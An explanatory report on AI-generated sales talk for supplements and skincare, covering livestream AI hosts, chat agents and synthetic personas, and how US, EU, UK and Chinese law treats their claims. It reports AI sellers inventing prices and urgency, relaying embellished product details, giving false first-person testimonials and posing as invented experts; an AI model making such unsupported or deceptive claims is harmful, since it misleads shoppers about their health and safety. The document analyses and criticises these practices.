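# AI-Generated Sales Talk for Health and Beauty Products: Misleading Claims, Consumer Harm and Advertising Law

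## How AI sales talk is produced and what counts as a claim

AI sales talk is speech or text that an AI system generates to persuade someone to buy a product. Buyers of supplements, skincare and medicines encounter it in recorded advertisements with a computer-generated presenter, in livestreams where an artificial figure shows products around the clock, and in chat windows on shopping sites. The words usually come from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Such a model can describe what a cream or a capsule does even if no one has told it, so its sales talk raises questions that older advertising did not.

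Live AI sales talk is already common in retail. JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers, said in its November 2026 results statement that its "digital human" hosts had served more than 100,000 merchants in total, and that the number of accounts broadcasting with them had grown by over 220% in a year (*京东集团发布2026年三季度业绩*, 东南网, 2026). In March the company put their cost at a tenth of a human host's (Yicai, 2026), and its merchants have been able to use them free since December 2025. In the United States, Amazon (2026) reported that active users of its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, had nearly doubled in a year, and its chief executive put the number of users over twelve months at more than 350 million (Customer Experience Dive, 2026). These figures are the companies' own, and they cover products such as printers and groceries as well as health and beauty products.

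### Who writes the words, and who checks them

For a recorded ad, the advertiser or a hired marketer writes a brief or script, often with a language model's help, and video and voice software turns it into a video of a person talking. That person may be a synthetic persona, such as an invented doctor, or a deepfake of a real person saying something they never said. The software works from whatever product information the advertiser supplies. Someone can check every word of the finished video before buyers see it, but the advertiser and the platform decide whether that happens. A seller who uses an invented doctor has little reason to arrange a careful review.

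*Click-to-Ask* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can draft such copy. The system was built for human livestreamers, but its drafting steps would work equally well for a video ad. The streamer uploads documents, pictures or audio about the product. The software also uses the product's name to fetch outside material, and a language model merges everything into a short record of price, specifications, features and service details. A second model, instructed to include everyday scenes and emotional cues, writes the pitch from that record. Finally, the software rewrites or removes terms on a banned list based on TikTok's community guidelines. The developers expect the resulting copy to go on air without further editing.

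A banned-word filter checks the copy for listed terms, not for accuracy about the product, so a false sentence about somebody's knees can pass if it contains none of those terms. A detail from the outside material may also reach the audience without anyone at the seller having read it. However, Yicai Global's *Growing AI Use Marks This Year's Double 11 Shopping Gala* (2026) quotes an executive at the Chinese livestream agency Qianxun who described leaving final judgment and accountability to staff.

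An AI host has to speak in real time, so most of the human work happens before the broadcast. *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* (404 Media) describes a virtual saleswoman who sells Brother printers on Taobao around the clock, even when nobody is watching. *Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) explains in detail how an AI host of the same name works on Chinese skincare livestreams. Chen runs the company that built it. The model works from a catalogue of 12 products, and each entry gives the key ingredients and their functions, the texture, suitable skin types, directions for use, talking points and a compliance disclaimer. A glossary describes 23 ingredients in neutral, non-medical language.

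When no one is commenting, the host reads prepared monologues, one per product. When a viewer comments, the software interrupts the monologue, classifies the comment as a question, a doubt, a compliment or an attack, and looks for a matching product record to add to the model's instructions. The model then drafts six replies. A scoring program marks down drafts that stray from the product, mention products they should not, or repeat earlier lines. The speech software then reads the highest-scoring draft aloud. In Chen's tests, the spoken reply started about 1.6 seconds after the comment.

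No person reads the reply before the host speaks, and one probably couldn't, since Chen puts the longest tolerable delay at about two seconds. The company has since run the host unattended on the streaming site Twitch, in English, selling the company's own product. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, requires a human to supervise any AI livestream, according to Sixth Tone's *How AI Hosts Flooded China's Livestream Platforms*, but a supervisor can probably do little more than stop the stream after the host has spoken.

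A chat sales agent is a language model that talks with shoppers on a website or app and tries to make a sale. The retailer, or a software firm working for it, writes standing instructions that the shopper never sees. The model typically receives these instructions along with the product listing, delivery and return terms, and the conversation so far. Its replies normally go straight to the shopper, though the company may read the logs afterwards.

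### What sellers ask for

Companies rarely publish the instructions they give these systems. The closest available example comes from *What Makes a Sale?* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a home-shopping channel with language models as both sellers and buyers, and prints its prompts, the written instructions to the models. The team wrote these prompts for research, but based the structure of the pitch on seven real sales scripts from a large retail company. One of the researchers works at GS Retail, a Korean retailer.

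In Choi and colleagues' setup, the model first writes a sales strategy. It picks a core audience and some secondary ones, translates product features into benefits, finds a reason to buy now, and prepares answers to two likely hesitations. It then turns the strategy into a spoken script of one to two minutes. The script must open by addressing "the buyer's current discomfort or situational needs", turn hesitations into selling points, and end by making the buyer feel that this is "a rare opportunity they might miss if they wait". The seller's personality can also be set: an "assertive" seller makes bold claims and pushes urgency hard, a "friendly" one tells personal anecdotes, and an "emotional" one talks about desires and transformation instead of specifications and numbers.

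The same prompt forbids invention and limits the model to details from the listing, though the model may "creatively interpret" them. These demands conflict when the model turns a feature into a benefit. This is harmless for a teapot, where "stackable" becomes "saves space". But for a serum, "contains niacinamide" becomes "fades dark spots", and for a capsule, "contains magnesium" becomes "helps you sleep". Each of those health and beauty benefits is a new factual statement about the buyer's body, and a model can produce it while following the instructions quite faithfully. The buyer's discomfort described in the opening also changes, from a long week for a tea set to what is likely to be a symptom for a supplement.

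The printed example shows that the simulated host can make unsupported claims despite the ban on invention. The host was selling a $32 gift box of blooming teas with a glass teapot and cup, and told viewers that the pieces would cost over $40 if bought separately. That price does not appear in the listing as Choi and colleagues summarise it. The host also said that Mother's Day was just days away, but the broadcast was dated 16 May. Mother's Day in the United States had already passed, since it falls on the second Sunday in May, which is never later than the 14th.

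A simulated buyer then asked the chat agent about care and packaging. The agent advised against microwaving, recommended washing by hand and promised extra protective wrapping. The summarised listing contains none of this. The full listing may have held more, and hand washing is sensible advice for glass anyway. But the agent also described the glass as high-quality and easy to clean, descriptions that first appeared in the sales strategy and broadcast script the seller model had written. Because the simulation passes each stage's output to the next, an embellishment in the pitch can reach the chat agent looking like product information.

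### Why a model states product facts nobody gave it

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model learned those likelihoods from its training text, which includes many product pages, reviews and advertisements, where phrases like "fragrance-free" and "dermatologist-tested" often appear near "moisturiser for sensitive skin". When a shopper asks whether a particular cream suits sensitive skin, the model is likely to use those phrases, whichever cream it is.

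Adding the catalogue entry to the prompt makes the right words more likely, but other words remain possible. Readers cannot tell from the finished sentence whether the model copied a property from the catalogue or added it because it tends to go with products of that kind. The risk of an unsupported claim is greatest when the shopper asks about something the catalogue does not cover. A model can say that it has no information, and developers can train it to do so more often, but sales copy seldom says this and the model's instructions encourage it to make a sale. When Chen withheld the product record from Ottilie, the share of replies free of claims from outside the catalogue fell from 86% to 43%.

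A statement that goes beyond the information the AI seller received is an unsupported claim, though it may still be true. For example, a cream that the AI seller calls fragrance-free without having that information may well contain no fragrance. But nobody has checked, and a shopper with a fragrance allergy can't tell whether the statement came from the catalogue or was a guess.

### Five kinds of sales statement

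Sales talk mixes statements that need very different kinds of backing, and the law treats them differently. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of statement | Skincare | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy claim: the product produces a particular effect | "This serum fades dark spots in four weeks." | "These capsules help you fall asleep faster." |
| Suitability claim: the product is right or safe for a particular buyer | "It's gentle enough for your eczema." | "You can take it with your blood pressure tablets." |
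| Testimonial: the speaker reports personal experience | "My redness was gone within days." | "I've taken it since spring and my knees stopped aching." |
| Claim of expertise: the speaker has relevant training or standing | "As a dermatologist, I give this to my own patients." | "After twenty years as a pharmacist, this is the one I trust." |
| Mere praise: opinion that nobody could test | "You're going to adore this cream." | "Your mornings deserve this little bottle." |

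One sentence can belong in several rows of the table. The pharmacist's line is a claim of expertise, but most listeners will also take it to mean that the supplement works. Praise can imply efficacy too. "The best capsule around" is opinion, but changing "around" to "for sore joints" implies that the capsule helps with sore joints. A white coat can suggest expertise even if the speaker never mentions training.

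In 新华网's *AI深度赋能2026年“双十一”* (2026), Liu Bo, the president of Alibaba's shopping site Tmall, described a keen hiker with sore knees who asks a language model for advice. The hiker receives a suggestion that the body may lack certain nutrients and a recommendation to top them up, then makes a purchase. Liu presented this as good marketing and said that such recommendations lead to purchases far more often than broad advertising does. The reply contains a suggested cause for the pain, an implied claim that a supplement will relieve it (efficacy), and advice that this particular person should take one (suitability), all without anyone having examined the knees.

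An AI host has no experience of using a product to report in a testimonial. When a viewer in one of Chen's tests asked for a face cream recommendation, the AI host Ottilie opened with a first-person story about using the product. Chen counts this as a strength because it makes the recommendation sound like a friend's advice. Such a testimonial is false as a report of the host's experience, even if it names every ingredient correctly.

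### A different claim for every viewer

A conventional advertisement is the same for everyone who sees it, so a regulator, a platform or a competitor can watch it once, write down its claims and ask for the evidence. A recorded ad with a synthetic persona can be checked the same way, although low production costs let a seller release many versions. So can part of an AI livestream, because a compliance officer could read Ottilie's 12 prepared monologues in one sitting.

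Chen trained the model on 1,475 sample comments to tailor its live replies to different kinds of viewers. It answers doubters with sympathy and a rebuttal, turns compliments into recommendations for the rest of the audience, and responds to hecklers with a joke. The training format also adds a sales cue to each reply, such as an invitation to claim a coupon or click the product link. Because the model's word choice is partly random, two viewers who ask the same question may hear different claims.

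Claims made in chat are harder to check because each conversation is private. If one shopper mentions eczema and another mentions a pregnancy when asking about the same serum, the agent may make two claims about whether the serum suits them that no employee wrote and no other customer will see. Even if a tester asks the agent a hundred questions and finds nothing wrong, the next shopper may phrase a question differently and get a false answer. Anyone who wants to know what the agent has told buyers needs the operator's logs or the buyers' screenshots.

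## What the law requires of a health or beauty claim

In the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China, a seller is legally responsible for what buyers understand from its sales talk, largely regardless of whether a copywriter or a language model wrote it. The four legal systems differ in how much evidence they require and in which claims they ban even when the evidence is good. Separate rules on fake testimonials and AI labels also apply.

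### The American deception test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, enforces a statute that bans deceptive business practices and specifically bans false advertising of foods, drugs, devices and cosmetics. The FTC (1983) summarized the case law in a policy statement it still relies on. Under that statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

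The FTC first works out what an ad claims from its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable viewer takes from the words, pictures and product name together. The FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance* gives the example of a weight-loss brochure with pictures of doctors in white coats, microscopes and a stack of medical journals. The pictures probably imply clinical proof even if the text doesn't mention any. If reasonable people could understand an ad in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, don't count. When a seller targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the ad.

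The FTC considers the whole course of dealing, so in a chat it would presumably read the shopper's messages along with the agent's. Suppose a shopper writes that her hands are cracked with eczema, and the agent answers, "This cream is just what your skin needs." She could reasonably take the reply as a promise about her eczema, even though it doesn't mention the condition.

The FTC rarely has trouble showing that a claim about a health product is material, because it presumes materiality for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety. The law generally allows praise that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, so "You're going to adore this cream" needs no proof. However, the FTC once acted against a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because other exaggerated claims in the ad led buyers to take the phrase seriously. An opinion can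 also be deceptive if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications, as "this is the one I trust" does when the speaker is not a pharmacist.

### Evidence before the claim

An objective claim also implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. The FTC (1984) explained in a second policy statement that buyers would rely less on claims if they knew the advertiser had no such basis. An advertiser therefore breaks the law by making such a claim before having evidence for it. The rule goes back to a 1972 case about a Pfizer product for minor burns and sunburn. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an early law review note, quotes the FTC's warning that the rule applies "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true".

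A company that lacks a reasonable basis for a claim when it runs the ad breaks the law, even if proof turns up later. The FTC may consider that proof when it decides whether a case is worth bringing, whether the earlier evidence was adequate, or how broad an order should be.

This legal duty, called substantiation, concerns the evidence a company has, so even a chat agent's guess can meet it. If the agent guesses that a cream is fragrance-free and the manufacturer already has laboratory results that show it, the company may well have adequate evidence. It may lack that evidence if the agent accurately repeats a catalogue entry that nobody ever tested.

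The amount of evidence depends on six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefit to buyers if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

A capsule advertised with the claim that it "helps you fall asleep faster" is a health product, which raises the standard of evidence. Buyers can't easily check the claim, because sleep varies from night to night and a placebo can seem to work. If the claim is false, they lose money and may put off an effective treatment. A cheap sleep aid that works would be valuable, so the FTC would not want research costs to keep true information from buyers, but high costs don't excuse having no evidence. The FTC would then ask what evidence sleep researchers would accept.

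For health products, these factors together form a standard called "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Experts in the relevant condition must have done the research objectively, using methods that their profession accepts. There must also be enough good evidence when weighed against everything else known on the subject, so an advertiser can't pick the one favourable study out of five. According to the FTC's 2022 guidance, this generally means randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to the product or to a comparison such as a placebo. Animal and test-tube studies are not enough without human trials. Customer surveys are never enough, even if three-quarters of buyers report better memory. Population studies can be enough if experts accept them as a substitute and a trial isn't feasible.

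The evidence must also fit the product. Studies of one ingredient may not support a claim about a drink that contains several, and a trial in people with poor circulation doesn't show that a tea improves thinking in healthy people. AI sellers are likely to make this kind of mistake, for example by turning "contains niacinamide" into "fades dark spots" when no one has checked whether the serum contains enough niacinamide to do that.

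Small qualifiers don't make such a claim acceptable. According to the guidance, "may" and "helps" are too vague, and buyers tend to hear "promising" as praise. A disclaimer also fails if it contradicts the claim, as with a phone app that was advertised as an acne treatment but carried a disclaimer saying it was for entertainment. A notice at the bottom of a chat window saying that AI can make mistakes would probably also be inadequate for a specific statement about the shopper's skin.

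### What *POM Wonderful* decided about trials

The leading modern case is *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (Srinivasan, 2015), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington. POM Wonderful, which had spent more than $35 million on research, advertised that its pomegranate juice and supplements could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction.

The heart claim rested largely on a study in which ten patients drank the juice for a year and nine did not. A measure of plaque in the neck arteries fell by up to 30% among the drinkers and rose by 9% among the others. Two later placebo-controlled trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference overall, but POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning them. For erectile dysfunction, it publicised results from a one-question measure, which narrowly missed statistical significance,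 and left out those from the validated questionnaire, which showed no effect.

Srinivasan distinguishes efficacy claims from establishment claims. For an efficacy claim, the Pfizer factors determine how much evidence the seller needs. In an establishment claim, the seller also states that science has shown the product works. A seller that mentions a specific kind of proof must have that proof, and one that says only "medically proven" needs evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientists. A language model can turn an efficacy claim into an establishment claim by adding "studies show". If it invents a particular trial, the seller cannot have the evidence claimed.

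The court upheld the FTC's finding that POM needed randomised controlled trials to claim that its products treat or prevent disease. It also upheld an order requiring at least one such trial for any future disease claim, but rejected a blanket requirement for two on free-speech grounds. It reasoned that a single excellent trial, along with other strong evidence, might convince every expert in the field, and that buyers would benefit from hearing about it. A company can still advertise weaker evidence if it makes the limits of that evidence clear. The words "preliminary" and "initial" didn't make the limits clear in POM's ads, which otherwise described the results in glowing terms.

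The evidence needed for health claims that don't concern disease, such as "supports your immune system", is still disputed. The FTC expressly declined to settle the question in POM's case, but in its 2022 guidance it expects trials for health benefits in general. Kelley Drye's *Misguided*, a critique from a law firm that advises advertisers, objects that the FTC is applying a drug-level standard to products that are not drugs. The objection has some merit, since the guidance states that it lacks the force of law and the FTC would have to establish in each case what experts require. But the court deferred to the FTC on that point once there was expert testimony, so a seller who relies on the objection takes a considerable risk.

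### When a cream or capsule becomes a drug

Good evidence may not be enough to make a claim lawful, because American law also restricts which products can carry which claims. *Is It a Cosmetic, a Drug, or Both?*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the agency classifies a product by its intended use. A cosmetic is for cleansing, beautifying or altering the appearance. A drug is for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A product other than a food is also a drug if it is intended to affect the structure or a function of the body. Claims on a label, in an ad or online can establish the intended use, as can an ingredient with a well-known medical purpose or the product's reputation among buyers.

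The same product can therefore change from a cosmetic to a drug when the sales talk changes. Massage oil sold to scent the skin is a cosmetic, but the same oil is a drug if it is sold to relieve muscle pain. The FDA's examples of drug claims include restoring hair growth, regenerating cells and reducing the production of melanin, the skin's pigment. A serum sold to make dark spots look lighter may count as a cosmetic, but an agent that explains how the serum slows melanin production has probably made a drug claim.

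A drug generally needs FDA approval before sale, or must follow a monograph, a published set of conditions for a class of non-prescription medicines. The FDA has no power to approve cosmetic claims in advance, as its *Cosmetics Labeling Claims* acknowledges, so unlawful claims can reach buyers and the agency has to find them afterwards. The FDA sent the warning letter *Herbal Dermals LLC FZ dba Gotucream* (2026) after a review of a website that promised "rapid relief from Balanitis pain" (balanitis is an inflammation of the head of the penis). Because of such claims, the FDA treated the cream as an unapproved new drug without testing whether it worked, which it didn't need to do.

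Supplements can carry broader claims than cosmetics because the part of the drug definition about bodily functions exempts food. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets makers use structure/function claims, which describe an effect on the normal body, such as "calcium builds strong bones". The maker must have evidence for the claim, notify the FDA, and print a disclaimer on the label that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not for treating disease. A maker may therefore be able to say that a capsule will "support healthy skin cells", while a cream sold with a promise to regenerate them would be a drug.

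The FTC pays little attention to this category in advertising. Its guidance describes an ad for a supplement called "Cold Away", with pictures of people sneezing and coughing and a claim that the product boosts the immune system to keep the nose and throat healthy in winter. According to the guidance, buyers will probably conclude that the product prevents colds, even without the name and pictures. The seller therefore needs evidence about colds, and the label disclaimer doesn't remove that need.

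### The European Union

The EU's general rule comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which national authorities enforce through their own laws. A claim is misleading if it is either false or presented in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer overall, and is also likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators and courts can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader can't supply it. The directive also bans some practices in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that a product can cure illness. The amendments that began to apply on 27 September 2026 deal mainly with environmental claims and the durability of goods, and leave these rules in place.

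Unlike American law, Regulation 1924/2006 allows sellers of food and supplements to make a health claim only if the EU has authorised it and the product meets the conditions attached. Sellers may say that a supplement with enough zinc "contributes to the maintenance of normal skin", and that one containing a milligram of melatonin reduces the time taken to fall asleep. Magnesium has authorised claims for muscles and tiredness but none for sleep, so an AI seller that says magnesium "helps you sleep" breaks the rule even if a new trial supports the claim.

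Health claims for many plant ingredients have waited years for a decision. In April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that sellers can't use these claims in the meantime unless they fall under a transitional exemption for older ones. A claim that a food reduces the risk of a disease needs its own authorisation, and EU food law forbids any suggestion that a food treats or cures one. The EU's health claims regulation also bans suggestions that health could suffer without the product, and recommendations from individual doctors. The AI-generated reply that Tmall's president praised, which suggested that a hiker with sore knees might lack certain nutrients, comes close to breaking the first of these two bans.

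Regulation 655/2013 sets six common criteria for cosmetic claims: legal compliance, truthfulness, evidential support, honesty, fairness and informed decision-making. There is no list of authorised claims for cosmetics. The evidence must match the claim, and must be stronger where a product that fails to work could put someone at risk. Under the honesty criterion, a claim must not go further than the test results. The company responsible for a cosmetic must also keep a product file, which must include proof of the claimed effect where the nature of that effect justifies it.

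Under EU law, a cream is a medicine rather than a cosmetic if the seller presents it as treating or preventing disease, or if it works by a pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action on the body. Some creams that soothe diseased skin by forming a physical barrier are sold as medical devices, which have a separate approval route.

### The United Kingdom

British consumer law comes from the EU directive. Since April 2025 the main rules have been in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

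But the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) makes most day-to-day decisions about health and beauty ads. It is an industry-funded body that applies an advertising code and can tell companies to withdraw claims. The code covers sellers' own websites and social media accounts as well as paid ads. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them, which is closer to the American rule than to the EU directive, which requires evidence on request.

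Section 12 of the code covers medicines, devices, health products and beauty products. Objective claims need evidence, including trials on people where relevant, and only a licensed medicine or a suitable medical device may carry a medical claim. Advertisers must not discourage people from seeking essential treatment for conditions that need medical supervision. Section 15 applies the authorised-claims system to food and supplements. Great Britain has kept its own register since leaving the EU, while Northern Ireland follows the EU list. Other laws can still block a claim on the register. For example, Britain generally treats melatonin as a prescription medicine, so a shop can't offer a melatonin capsule as an ordinary sleep supplement.

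Great Britain kept the EU's common criteria for cosmetic claims. A British seller of face cream must therefore follow much the same rules on what it can claim as a French seller, but may have to show its evidence earlier and to a different body.

### China

Under China's Advertising Law, ads for medicines and medical devices must not guarantee that the product works or is safe, give cure rates, or compare it with rivals. Ads for anything outside medicine must not mention treating disease or use medical terms that could make buyers mistake the product for a drug.

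In China, "health food" is a legal category for products that have gone through a special registration or filing, including many supplements. These products may claim only the functions covered by their registration, such as helping to improve sleep. Their ads must not guarantee the effect, mention preventing or treating disease, or imply that people need the product to stay healthy, and must state that the product cannot replace medicine. Ordinary foods may not claim health functions. Even with a good trial, a seller of plain herbal tea can't claim that it improves sleep unless the tea is first registered as a health food.

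Cosmetics come under a separate regulation that took effect in 2021. Sellers must not state or imply a medical effect, and companies must publish a summary of the evidence for most efficacy claims. Under the drug regulator's rules, the type of evidence required depends on the claim. A company can support a moisturising claim with published literature, research data or tests. A soothing claim requires a test of some kind, and a claim to repair skin or fade dark spots requires a trial on people.

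*Selling Through Livestreams in China?* (Huld) explains when measures that took effect in February 2026 make a livestream subject to China's Advertising Law. The law applies, for example, when a person with "a certain level of influence", other than the seller, recommends a product, or when someone edits a clip from a livestream and reposts it as promotion. An AI host that a shop runs for itself may not fit the first case, since it is hardly an influential person separate from the seller. But edited clips of the host reposted as promotion would fit the second, and a catch-all provision could cover the broadcast too. Ads for medicines, medical devices and health foods also need official review before publication, which is difficult to reconcile with a model that composes new answers during the broadcast.

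### One cream, four claims

The table shows how each legal system would probably treat four statements an agent might make when selling a plain moisturising cream that has no approval as a medicine or device.

| Claim | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moisturises" | Cosmetic claim; reasonable basis needed | Cosmetic claim; proof in the product file | Cosmetic claim; documents needed before publication | Cosmetic claim; literature, data or tests |
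| "Supports the skin barrier" | Cosmetic if it means keeping moisture in; drug if it means changing how skin cells work | Cosmetic claim; proof of that specific effect | As in the EU, with human trials where relevant | Probably a "repair" claim; trial on people needed |
| "Calms eczema" | Forbidden unless the cream meets drug rules | Forbidden for a cosmetic | Forbidden for a cosmetic | Forbidden for a cosmetic |
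| "Cures eczema" | Forbidden without drug approval for that use | Forbidden for a cosmetic; blacklisted if false | As in the EU | Forbidden for a cosmetic; guarantees forbidden even for medicines |

The first claim sounds trivial but still needs evidence. *Health Claims*, an older FTC page for businesses, makes clear that calling a product a cosmetic doesn't remove the duty to back up objective statements about it. Measurements of moisture in treated and untreated skin would probably be enough.

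"Supports the skin barrier" needs more evidence. The barrier is the outer layer of skin that keeps water in and irritants out, so the seller ought to have measured something like water loss through the skin. The agent's follow-up answers also matter. If a shopper asks how the cream works and the agent says it restarts the skin's own lipid production, an American seller has moved closer to claiming an effect on bodily function, and a European seller to claiming a metabolic action.

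Evidence alone isn't enough for the third claim. Even a seller with an excellent eczema trial can't advertise the effect unless the cream has gone through the route for medicines or devices. The United States has one relatively easy route, the skin protectant monograph. Arnall Golden Gregory's *A Rose by Any Other Name*, a law firm's note, explains that a non-prescription eczema cream can use it if the active ingredient is colloidal oatmeal, a fine oat powder. The Rose Sheet's *Colloidal Oatmeal Among 19 Actives Cleared By Skin Protectant Monograph* gives the permitted wording: the product "temporarily protects and helps relieve minor skin irritation and itching" due to eczema and several other causes. "Calms eczema" is looser, and a model that paraphrases freely will often drop "temporarily" and "minor".

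Sellers ordinarily have no lawful way to make the fourth claim, "cures eczema". Eczema is usually a long-term condition with treatments but no known cure, so the claim would be false even for a licensed medicine that controls the condition well.

A word filter could catch some of this by blocking "eczema" in the agent's replies, but a shopper who has described their symptoms would understand "calms those itchy red patches you described" to mean the same thing. European and British sellers sometimes write that a moisturiser is "suitable for eczema-prone skin", which can remain a cosmetic claim because it describes who can use the cream without promising any effect on the disease. The same phrase is riskier as a direct answer to "What should I use to treat my eczema?"

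### "Safe for you during pregnancy"

If a shopper tells the agent that she is pregnant and asks whether she can use the cream, the answer "Yes, it's safe for you during pregnancy" is a suitability claim. Because it involves no promise of treatment, it doesn't by itself turn the cream into a drug in the United States, the EU or the UK. But the claim requires evidence that a seller of moisturiser is unlikely to have.

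A claim that a face cream is safe during pregnancy is plainly material under American law, and the FTC requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims about safety as well as benefits. According to FTC guidance, separate studies of two ingredients may not show that the combination is safe, and where safety is a concern, a study must be large and long enough to detect side effects. Few companies would test a face cream on pregnant women, so the seller would have to rely on other evidence that experts accept, such as what toxicologists know about each ingredient and how much of it passes through the skin. If the cream contains something pregnant women should avoid, the seller may also have to disclose that without being asked.

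EU and British law require every cosmetic to have a safety assessment covering normal and reasonably foreseeable use. That gives the seller a starting point, but the assessment may not examine pregnancy in any depth. Under the common criteria, a seller also can't present mere compliance with the law as a special benefit, so it can't advertise a cream as "safe" simply because the cream passed the compulsory assessment. To claim that the cream is safe in pregnancy, the seller would need evidence specific to pregnancy and, in the UK, would need to hold it before the agent made the claim.

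China has the strictest rules. Its 2021 classification rules for cosmetics treat products advertised for pregnant or breastfeeding women as having "new" functions, so they must be registered before sale. An agent that advertised an ordinary cream for these women would therefore make an unlawful claim, even if the cream was safe.

The words "for you" add a promise about the individual shopper. The agent has no information about her allergies, medicines or medical history unless she mentions them, and evidence about pregnant women in general can't support a guarantee to one woman. The agent could report what the manufacturer's assessment covered, or say that it lacks the information and suggest asking a midwife or pharmacist.

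Some pregnancy claims for supplements are lawful. The EU list of authorised health claims allows sellers to say that folate contributes to the growth of maternal tissue during pregnancy, provided the product contains enough of it. The authorisation covers only that claim about folate, not an assurance that a capsule with nine other ingredients is safe for the person asking.

### Why "the model made it up" is a weak defence

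Laws on misleading claims protect buyers, and an honest mistake misleads a buyer as much as a lie does, so under most of these laws liability depends on the claim's effect rather than the seller's intent. In the POM case, the company's former president argued that the FTC hadn't shown he knew the ads were misleading. Srinivasan answered that the FTC needs to prove an individual's knowledge only when it seeks money. Liability for an order to stop is strict, so it applies even to advertisers who didn't know their claims were misleading.

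Blaming the model may even make matters worse for an American seller. The seller had to possess and rely on evidence before making the claim. If it says the model invented the claim, it comes close to admitting that it relied on no evidence. Its best hope is that the claim was true and that adequate evidence was already in its files.

In the European Union, too, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to let courts and authorities stop misleading practices without proof of intention or negligence. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had given a customer the wrong end date for his contract. The court held that this was a misleading practice even though the company had not meant to mislead and only one person received the information. A chatbot's false answer to one shopper in a private chat looks very similar.

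A company's knowledge matters more when an authority wants to punish it. The FTC generally has to prove some form of knowledge before it can collect civil penalties from a company that isn't already under an order. In the UK, a trader charged with a crime over a misleading claim can defend itself by showing that the claim resulted from a mistake or something beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. A company that tested its agent thoroughly and corrected errors would have a better defence than one that never read the logs. Once complaints or logs show that an agent keeps inventing claims, a company would find it hard to claim ignorance in any jurisdiction.

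China's Advertising Law makes a similar distinction among those who help with a false ad. Agencies, publishers and endorsers share liability with the advertiser for harm from products that affect life and health, even if they didn't know the ad was false. For other products, they share liability only if they knew or should have known. Huld reports that the livestream measures make the operator of the broadcast responsible for unlawful AI content and require the operator to watch the stream in real time and correct mistakes immediately.

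In American drug law, the FDA's regulation defines a product's "intended use" as the objective intent of those responsible for the product. Their own statements, or those of their representatives, can show that intent. If a shop instructs its AI agent to recommend a cream for eczema, the intent is clear. If the agent recommends it for eczema only once and against its instructions, the shop could argue that the recommendation isn't evidence of its intent. That argument becomes much weaker if the shop learns what the agent is saying and lets it continue.

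## Rules on invented speakers, testimonials and AI labels

A seller with excellent evidence that a cream works can still break the law through its choice of who recommends the cream in an ad. A grateful customer or a dermatologist gives viewers a reason to trust the product claim, and that reason can be false even if the claim is true. In the United States, the main rules are endorsement rules that the FTC wrote for human speakers and later extended to artificial ones. Newer laws in New York, California, China, the European Union and South Korea deal with AI speakers directly, usually by requiring a label. Most of these laws took effect in 2026.

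### When a speaker counts as an endorser

The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies the ban on deception to people who recommend products. The guides interpret the law but don't have legal force, so the FTC still has to prove deception in each case. The FTC defines an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers are likely to take for the opinion or experience of someone other than the advertiser, and this includes testimonials.

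Since 2023 the definition has included speakers who only "appear to be" individuals. During the consultation, one commenter suggested that if the FTC meant virtual influencers, which are computer-generated personas, it should say so. *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026) describes how these personas post, gather followers and endorse brands although no such person exists. The FTC answered that it also meant the writers of fake reviews and organisations that don't exist.

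Some speakers in ads are not endorsers. In one FTC example, an announcer whom viewers know only as the voice of a drug company, and who offers no personal opinion, speaks for the company. In another, an actor demonstrates a home exercise machine. Explaining who designed it, how it works and what it costs is not an endorsement, but calling it the best machine "I have ever tried" is, even though the line is scripted.

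An AI host can switch between acting as a shop's spokesperson and giving a testimonial within a minute. Under American rules, the skincare host Ottilie would probably count as the shop's spokesperson while it reads out a list of ingredients, but its first-person story about using a face cream would be a testimonial. A chat agent makes the same switch when it answers questions about delivery and then says it loves a serum.

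An endorser must honestly hold the opinion in the ad, and must use the product if the ad says they do. A synthetic persona can do neither. A consumer's endorsement also counts as a claim that the product works, so the advertiser needs the same evidence as if it had made the claim directly.

The guides require more from people presented as experts, who must have the expertise that the ad suggests and must have used it to evaluate the product at least as thoroughly as other experts would. A chemical engineer who recommends a car as "an engineer" misleads viewers, and a "doctor" in a hearing-aid ad who knows little about hearing probably does too. An invented dermatologist has no training and has examined nothing, so an ad in which one endorses a cream is deceptive even if most real dermatologists would recommend that cream.

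Genuine testimonials can also mislead. The FTC describes an acne website that prints accurate customer stories next to stock photos of people with near-perfect skin. The photos exaggerate how much the customers improved, and an AI-generated face with flawless skin would have the same effect. An ad that presents its speakers as actual customers must either show those customers or clearly disclose that it doesn't.

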